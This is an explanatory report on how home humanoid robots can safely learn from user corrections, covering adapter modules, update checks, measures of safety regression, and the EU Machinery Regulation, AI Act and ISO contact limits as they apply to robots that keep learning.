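Even if her preference did reach the shared network, it would have little effect. If 95 other households want the robot to stop at 0.6 metres and she wants 1.2, the average is 0.61. Fleet learning suits skills that everyone needs, such as grasping a mug without spilling. The robot should keep personal preferences separately, so that other households' preferences do not override hers and hers do not change how robots behave elsewhere.

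### Small modules on a frozen network

Small, reversible modules on a frozen main network can keep them separate. A common type, the low-rank adapter, adds a correction to a layer of the network:

W′ = W + BA

W is the layer's original table of numbers, which stays fixed, and B and A are two much smaller tables that learning can change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain about 66,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. Deleting B and A restores the original layer exactly.

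Freezing the network does not prevent all forgetting. SkillsCrafter, one of the systems in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, learned 18 manipulation skills with adapters designed not to overwrite one another. It still showed 16 per cent forgetting, compared with 20.8 per cent for the best alternative.

Separate modules also help a robot distinguish between different causes. SplitAdapter, another system in the survey, estimates an object's weight separately from other changes in how the robot moves. With a 6-kilogram load, heavier than any in its training, the robot completed 93.3 per cent of its tasks, compared with 60 per cent for an adapter that mixed the two. A home robot has a similar problem when a worn joint makes its arm sag and the woman pushes it back up, because it should recalibrate the joint rather than learn that she likes her tea served higher.

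A personal module can stop working properly when the main network changes. Suppose the main network stops the robot at 60 centimetres and the woman's module adds 30. If the manufacturer releases a new network that stops at 50, the robot will stop 80 centimetres from her instead of 90, although nobody in the house asked for the change. The manufacturer could avoid this by storing her preference as a distance of 90 centimetres, or by retesting every personal module before it replaces the network.

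### Checking an update before the robot keeps it

Nguyen and colleagues propose that each update pass a series of checks before it takes effect. A cap on the update's size comes first because it uses the fewest resources. The robot then tries the update in a simulator or a learned model of the world. The third check tests whether the robot's safety-critical abilities have got worse, and the fourth tests whether the change matches what people intended.

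The simulated trial can miss problems if the simulator doesn't match the robot. If a technician has replaced the robot's gripper but the simulator still models the old one, a grip that would crush a cup may pass the trial. Nguyen and colleagues suggest allowing only small changes to the robot's grasp until it has gathered enough experience with the new gripper.

One group of researchers knows of no humanoid system that explicitly requires updates to preserve safety-critical abilities. An update could make a robot better at fetching things on average but worse at something it rarely does, such as letting go when a sleeve catches in its gripper. The researchers want a rule that no update may lower the robot's score on any protected ability. They also recognise that a robot has to forget some things, such as the calibration of a hand it no longer has, so engineers must decide which abilities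 to protect.

Such a rule would need a fixed baseline. Suppose engineers compare each version only with the one before it and dismiss a drop of one percentage point as measurement error. After 20 updates, a robot that used to obey 99 per cent of spoken stop commands might obey only 79 per cent, despite passing every test.

Rare faults also take many trials to find. A robot that ignores one stop command in 20 has a 36 per cent chance of passing 20 tests without a mistake, and a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100. Owners will not repeat a test 100 times after every correction, so manufacturers would have to run most of these tests in simulation or on their own robots, which may not have the worn joints of the robot in the home. It is safer to keep some abilities out of the network altogether. If a stop button cuts power to the motors directly, no update to the network can weaken it.

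### Measuring change over months

Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures for tracking a robot over time, because a test on one day cannot show whether it is slowly getting worse. In the invented example below, a woman hurts her shoulder and can no longer reach as far, so the robot has to learn to bring things closer.

| | Before the injury | Just after | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates |
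|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries she does not correct | 90% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 86% |

The researchers count a robot as recovered once it comes within a chosen margin of its earlier performance. With a margin of 5 per cent, this robot needs to reach 85.5 per cent, which takes three updates. Suppose it also had three older skills. Handing over cups has stayed at its best score of 95 per cent, but folding has fallen from a best of 90 per cent to 87, and obeying stop commands from 100 to 94. One of the robot's last 20 updates took it outside its safe limits.

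| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate | 1 divided by the number of updates needed to recover | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Transient cost | Total shortfall until recovery: 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Forgetting rate | Average fall from the best past score: (0 + 0.03 + 0.06) / 3 | 0.03 |
| Safety-regression rate | Share of updates that left the robot outside its limits | 1/20 = 0.05 |

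This robot's forgetting rate is only 0.03, yet it now ignores six stop commands in a hundred. The safety-regression rate also counts every violation equally, whether the robot came one centimetre too close or thirty, and whether the update lasted an hour or a month. Engineers would need to check each protected ability separately and record how serious each violation was.

Reporting several measures is still useful because a single score can hide trade-offs. On LIBERO, a test of lifelong learning, simply training a robot on one task after another prepared it better for new tasks than methods designed for lifelong learning did, but the robot remembered old tasks less well. No standard test yet shows whether a humanoid can improve from its own experience while both its surroundings and its body change. Nguyen and colleagues consider the lack of such a test the most important gap in the field.

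To measure the adaptation rate, engineers need to know when the change happened, which is especially hard to tell with preferences. A woman may gradually come to dislike a robot arm she used to accept, whereas an injury happens at a specific time. A robot can detect a damaged joint by comparing its sensor readings with the expected values, but it has no such signal when a person's preferences change.

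A rise in corrections can suggest that a robot's settings no longer suit its user. If a woman usually corrects one delivery in 20, the chance that she would correct at least four of the next 20 without any real change is about 1.6 per cent. But the corrections might come from a visitor, and a user who has given up correcting the robot would produce no rise. The robot should therefore also ask its user from time to time whether its settings still suit them, particularly after an illness or a stay in hospital.

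### Following one correction

This invented example shows how these checks could work together at home. A robot normally stops with its gripper 60 centimetres from a woman's chest. One evening, while it is bringing her the television remote, someone pulls the gripper 15 centimetres closer to her. The robot finishes the handover there, then proposes 45 centimetres as the new stopping distance for her.

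The robot first logs the force and timing of the pull, the object it was carrying, its estimate of who pulled, and its confidence in that estimate. It also logs the old and new distances and the version of its main network. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no agreed way exists to audit a learned change, and without this log nobody could trace a later problem back to the pull.

The software then tests the update in simulation with other objects and finds that the robot also brings hot tea to within 45 centimetres of the person. The safety filter would still stop the robot at its limit for hot drinks, say 50 centimetres, but the test shows that the robot now applies what it learned about the remote to tea. The software therefore restricts the change to light, cold objects and checks that the robot still stops on command and yields to pushes.

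Before making the change, the robot shows the woman the new distance with an empty gripper and asks whether she wants it. If she agrees, the update applies only to her robot. The robot saves the old setting and can return to it later.

| Step | Mistake it could catch | Mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The robot cannot tell who pulled | Her grandson pulled, but the robot is sure it was her |
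| Testing | The robot would also bring hot tea closer | Her grandson's preference is safe but does not suit her |
| Release | She says the distance is wrong | She agrees because she feels she should |
| Rollback | She keeps pushing the arm away afterwards | She puts up with the distance in silence |

No single step catches every problem, and the last two could fail to protect a person who rarely objects. A carer could check the log once a month and ask her about any change that brought the robot closer.

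A change to the shared network needs a slower release because one mistake reaches every home. Suppose an update causes one extra spill in every 1,000 deliveries, and each robot makes ten deliveries a day. If the manufacturer sends it to 10,000 homes at once, it will cause about 100 extra spills on the first day. If ten robots try it for a week first, they will make 700 deliveries and have only a 50 per cent chance of causing an extra spill. A hundred robots would make 7,000 deliveries in that week and almost certainly cause at least one, but the manufacturer would still have to tell it apart from ordinary spills.

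Rolling back an update can also undo later changes that the user wants to keep. Suppose the woman accepts the 45 centimetres on Monday, asks the robot on Thursday to move more slowly, and changes her mind about the distance on Friday. If the robot restores all of Sunday's settings, it will also return to its old speed. If each change has its own module, the robot can undo the distance change and keep the slower speed.

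Restoring old settings is also not enough if the correction remains in the training data. A method like RECAP trains on all its past recordings, so the robot could learn the same mistake again in the next round. The manufacturer would have to remove the recording of the pull, or at least its "good" mark, and find any later updates that relied on it.

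## What EU law and safety standards require of robots that learn

Some of these precautions will become legal duties in the European Union on 20 January 2027, at least for robots that count as machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will then replace a directive from 2006. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, meet the safety requirements in Annex III and attach the CE mark. Machines lawfully on the market before 20 January 2027 can stay there under the old rules. A robot bought before then could therefore keep learning for ten years without having to meet the new requirements.

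### Whether a home robot counts as machinery

The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under EU rules on low-voltage equipment or radio equipment. One example in the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, is a washing machine with Wi-Fi. The Regulation does not define "household appliance". A robot that only vacuums seems to qualify and a robotic arm that helps people out of a chair does not, but a humanoid that does both is hard to classify.

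A manufacturer that calls its humanoid an appliance would avoid every requirement in Annex III and have to meet only more general product safety rules. The exclusion covers only appliances meant for domestic use, so a version made for care homes could face stricter rules than the same robot in a private flat, where there are no staff to supervise it.

### What the control system has to do

For a robot that counts as machinery, the main rules on learning are in section 1.2.1 of Annex III. Some of these rules cover all machines, while others cover only those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy.

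| Requirement | Machines it covers |
|---|---|
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation | All |
| A log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload | All |
| No actions beyond the "defined task and movement space" | Self-evolving |
| A record of how software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions, kept for one year | Self-evolving |
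| It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety | Self-evolving |

The first rule allows learning as long as it cannot create a hazard. A robot may learn to approach from the right, but not to reduce a minimum distance that protects someone from hot tea. The rule also covers changes by operators, so it still applies when an owner requests the change. It should also apply to small changes that add up to a hazard. If eight small requests to hurry took an arm past a safe speed, the manufacturer could hardly defend itself by showing that each step was harmless.

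How well the rule on task and movement space protects people depends on how narrowly the manufacturer defines the task and the space. Defining the task as "household assistance" and the space as "the home" would permit almost anything. A useful definition would be narrower, such as carrying hot drinks with the gripper at least 50 centimetres from any person.

If a safety filter shortens an approach, that decision belongs in the one-year record, but a push that changes a preference outside the safety system need not appear there. Section 1.1.9 separately requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software or its configuration, but it is unclear whether a learned stopping distance is part of the configuration. If a drift took two years, the records of how it began could also be gone by the end. Both sets of records exist only to let a manufacturer show an authority that the machine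 complies, so these rules give a carer no right to read them.

The duty to keep the machine correctable does not specify who must be able to correct it. A manufacturer might meet it by restoring old settings remotely, but that would not help a woman who needs the arm to move now. She would need the emergency stop, which must work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. The machine must also not drop anything it is holding, so if the emergency stop cuts power to the motors, the gripper must stay closed without power.

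Annex III also requires manufacturers to reduce the operator's discomfort and psychological stress to the minimum possible. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond appropriately to people's words, gestures, facial expressions and movements, and communicate what it is going to do and why. A robot that announces "I'll carry cups lower from now on" does some of this. But the duty to explain is towards operators, who include anyone who adjusts the machine, so it may not cover a visitor who only sits within the robot's reach.

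### When an outside body has to check the learning

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. Part A of Annex I lists the exceptions that always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Two of these exceptions cover systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. One applies to such systems sold separately as safety components, and the other to machines with such systems built in.

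The Regulation defines a "safety function" as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Learning which side someone likes the robot to approach from does not protect anyone, so it is not a safety function and does not need assessment by a notified body.

| What the robot learns | Likely assessment |
|---|---|
| Where to stop and how firmly to hold, within limits that a fixed filter enforces | By the manufacturer |
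| How quickly the filter lets it use up the safety margin | By a notified body |
| When a person is in danger, with a network that keeps learning and triggers the stop | By a notified body |

This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep learning out of the safety filter. It also means outsiders might never examine how the robot learns preferences.

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) advise that a notified body's assessment covers only the embedded learning system, not the complete machine. A machine does not need another outside assessment just because it contains a bought-in safety component that a notified body has already assessed. The manufacturer still has to assess the whole robot, including what happens when learned preferences keep pushing it against its limits.

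### Trained before sale, then frozen

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, describes considerable debate about its meaning. Suppose a robot uses a neural network to recognise people and stop before it hits them. The manufacturer trained the network before sale and then fixed its parameters, as is usual for machine learning systems. A notified body must assess this network if "self-evolving" covers any behaviour that came from machine learning, but not if the term covers only systems that learn after sale.

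Intertek favours an interpretation based on what a system can do, not only on when it learns. The recitals offer some support, because they justify outside assessment partly by these systems' opacity and dependence on data, which a frozen network shares. However, Intertek sells certification, so a broad interpretation would bring it more work.

The narrower interpretation fits the wording better. The recitals exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network can do neither. But the same sentence describes the exempt software as programmed only to execute certain automated functions, which is an odd description of a trained network. Annex I, though, requires both machine learning and self-evolving behaviour. Boy and Juncker (2024), in *Control systems in the new regulation*, likewise treat machine learning as one of two properties that identify the products notified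 bodies must certify. If every trained model were self-evolving, the requirement for self-evolving behaviour would be redundant.

Manufacturers are still waiting for official guidance on AI safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission's expert group had approved four chapters of the official guide by 5 November 2026, but the editors had not yet agreed on the text about these functions. Officials confirmed that the guide is not legally binding, according to the minutes of the Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

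Robots that receive a new network every month are even harder to classify. Each network stays fixed while it runs, but the robot's behaviour changes as the manufacturer trains new versions on corrections from homes. The dispute also applies to a fixed safety filter if it relies on a trained network to find people in the camera image. A cautious manufacturer would have a notified body assess such a network whichever interpretation is eventually accepted.

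### A robot that learns to come closer and grip harder

Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot that stops 60 centimetres from a seated person and steadies her forearm with a force of 10 newtons. She can teach it to come as close as 50 centimetres and to use up to 15 newtons. Fixed limits are supposed to prevent it from coming any closer or using more force.

The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the robot's behaviour, so it has to cover the whole range of behaviour the robot can learn, including combinations. For example, a distance of 50 centimetres may be safe with a television remote, but the manufacturer also has to consider hot tea. Similarly, a force of 15 newtons may be safe on a healthy arm, but the assessment has to consider fragile skin too.

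This wording fits unintended learning less well, such as when a robot misinterprets a push, but other rules cover it. Errors in the control system's logic and reasonably foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer must also plan for foreseeable misuse, which the Regulation defines as use outside the instructions that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. A grandchild tugging on the robot's arm would be an example.

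Some later changes count as a "substantial modification", and whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. The change must meet all of these conditions:

1. Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine is on the market or in service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
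4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Because of the last condition, an unplanned update could make the robot more dangerous without being a substantial modification, if no new protective devices are needed. The table shows how the definition applies to the invented robot, though a court could decide some of these cases differently.

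| Change | Likely status | Who has the manufacturer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| The woman teaches it to stop at 52 cm and hold with 14 N | Within the original risk assessment | The manufacturer |
| Her pushes take it to an unsafe 40 cm | The robot fails section 1.2.1 | The manufacturer |
| An update allows 25 N to help people stand, as planned at sale | Within the original assessment, if that covered the higher force | The manufacturer |
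| The same update was not planned and needs a new sensor in the safety control system | Substantial modification | The manufacturer, which must assess the robot again |
| The woman installs software that removes the limits, and the robot now needs new protective devices | Substantial modification | Not the woman, if she did it for her own use |

In the first two cases, the woman taught the robot in the way the manufacturer designed it to be taught, so her teaching was ordinary use. If that teaching could take the robot past a safe limit, the design was faulty from the start.

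The exemption in the last row covers non-professional users who modify their own machine for their own use. A son who removes the limits on his mother's robot might not qualify, because she owns the robot and bears the risk. A care home would not qualify. The exemption also fits robots rented by the hour poorly, since the customer does not own the machine.

A separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, covers compensation when a defective robot injures someone. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it was defective, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to blame the owner for what the robot learned.

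### The AI Act after July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was going to apply its high-risk requirements directly to machine safety systems that learn. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply to high-risk systems in machinery, including the one that classifies them and a new one on real-world testing. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

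Those requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data and human oversight, as well as its rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The last two matter most for a robot that changes in the home. Section 1.2.1 may apply without those requirements for the first year and a half.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because workers can be seriously injured or killed when an AI system meant to protect them fails. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without removing them. It adds that the effect depends on what the Commission writes, so the criticism cannot yet be confirmed or dismissed.

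Under the AI Act, an AI system in a product is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment and the system is either a safety component or the product itself. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or user assistance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Learning to approach a person from the right is a convenience, but a robot that learns how firmly to hold a forearm could endanger someone unless a separate filter limits it to harmless grips.

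A Wi-Fi robot that counts as an appliance, and so is exempt from the Machinery Regulation, would fall under the radio equipment rules. The AI Act's high-risk requirements can still apply directly to products under those rules. But under the Omnibus, a product does not become high-risk if it needs an outside assessment solely for risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference. Many home robots could therefore fall outside both the Machinery Regulation's and the AI Act's requirements for learning safety systems.

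A robot that reads people's emotions can also come under the AI Act through the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes emotion recognition in any product. The requirements for these listed uses apply from 2 December 2027. A robot that infers fear from someone's face could be covered, while one that backs away when the person leans back might not be. The law could therefore make robots that detect fear more expensive to build than robots that don't.

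### Standards and contact limits

Annex III does not specify how close a robot may come or how hard it may press. Manufacturers usually take these limits from technical standards. If the EU has formally listed a standard, a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In April 2026, the European Commission was finishing a review of about 670 existing machinery standards and planned to relist them, with restrictions where they fall short of new requirements such as those on AI. A manufacturer can therefore follow an older standard completely and still have to prove by other means that its robot's learning is safe.

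ISO 13482 is the main international standard for robots that help people in daily life. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them, and excludes medical devices and industrial robots. Work on a revision has since widened the scope to service robots in general. The 2014 edition requires manufacturers to keep wrong autonomous decisions from causing unacceptable risk, which applies to a robot that has learned the wrong thing, but has no procedure for reassessing a robot each time its behaviour changes after sale.

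ISO/TS 15066, from 2016, gives contact limits for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. ISO incorporated this content into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications. The limits below are from the 2016 document and apply when a robot presses or clamps part of the body.

| Body region | Maximum force | Maximum pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
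| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 180–190 N/cm² |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² |

For a brief impact, the limits are twice as high, except on the head and face, where designers should prevent contact as far as possible. A robot has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. If it pressed on a forearm with 100 newtons through an edge of half a square centimetre, the force would be below its limit, but the pressure of 200 newtons per square centimetre would be too high.

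These limits were written for industrial work. The pressure limits come from tests of how much pressure healthy adults could take before they began to feel pain, and they don't account for fragile skin, numbness or illness. All the limits also rely on someone assessing a particular task in a particular workplace, which is difficult when learning keeps changing the task.

The forearm limit is more than ten times the 15-newton maximum that Lu and colleagues set for their humanoid. A robot that learned to hold an old woman's wrist with 100 newtons over a wide enough area would comply with the industrial figures even if it bruised her. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to allow for differences in operators' strength and stamina, and to assess the risks of the intended use. A manufacturer that sells a robot for frail people therefore needs lower limits.
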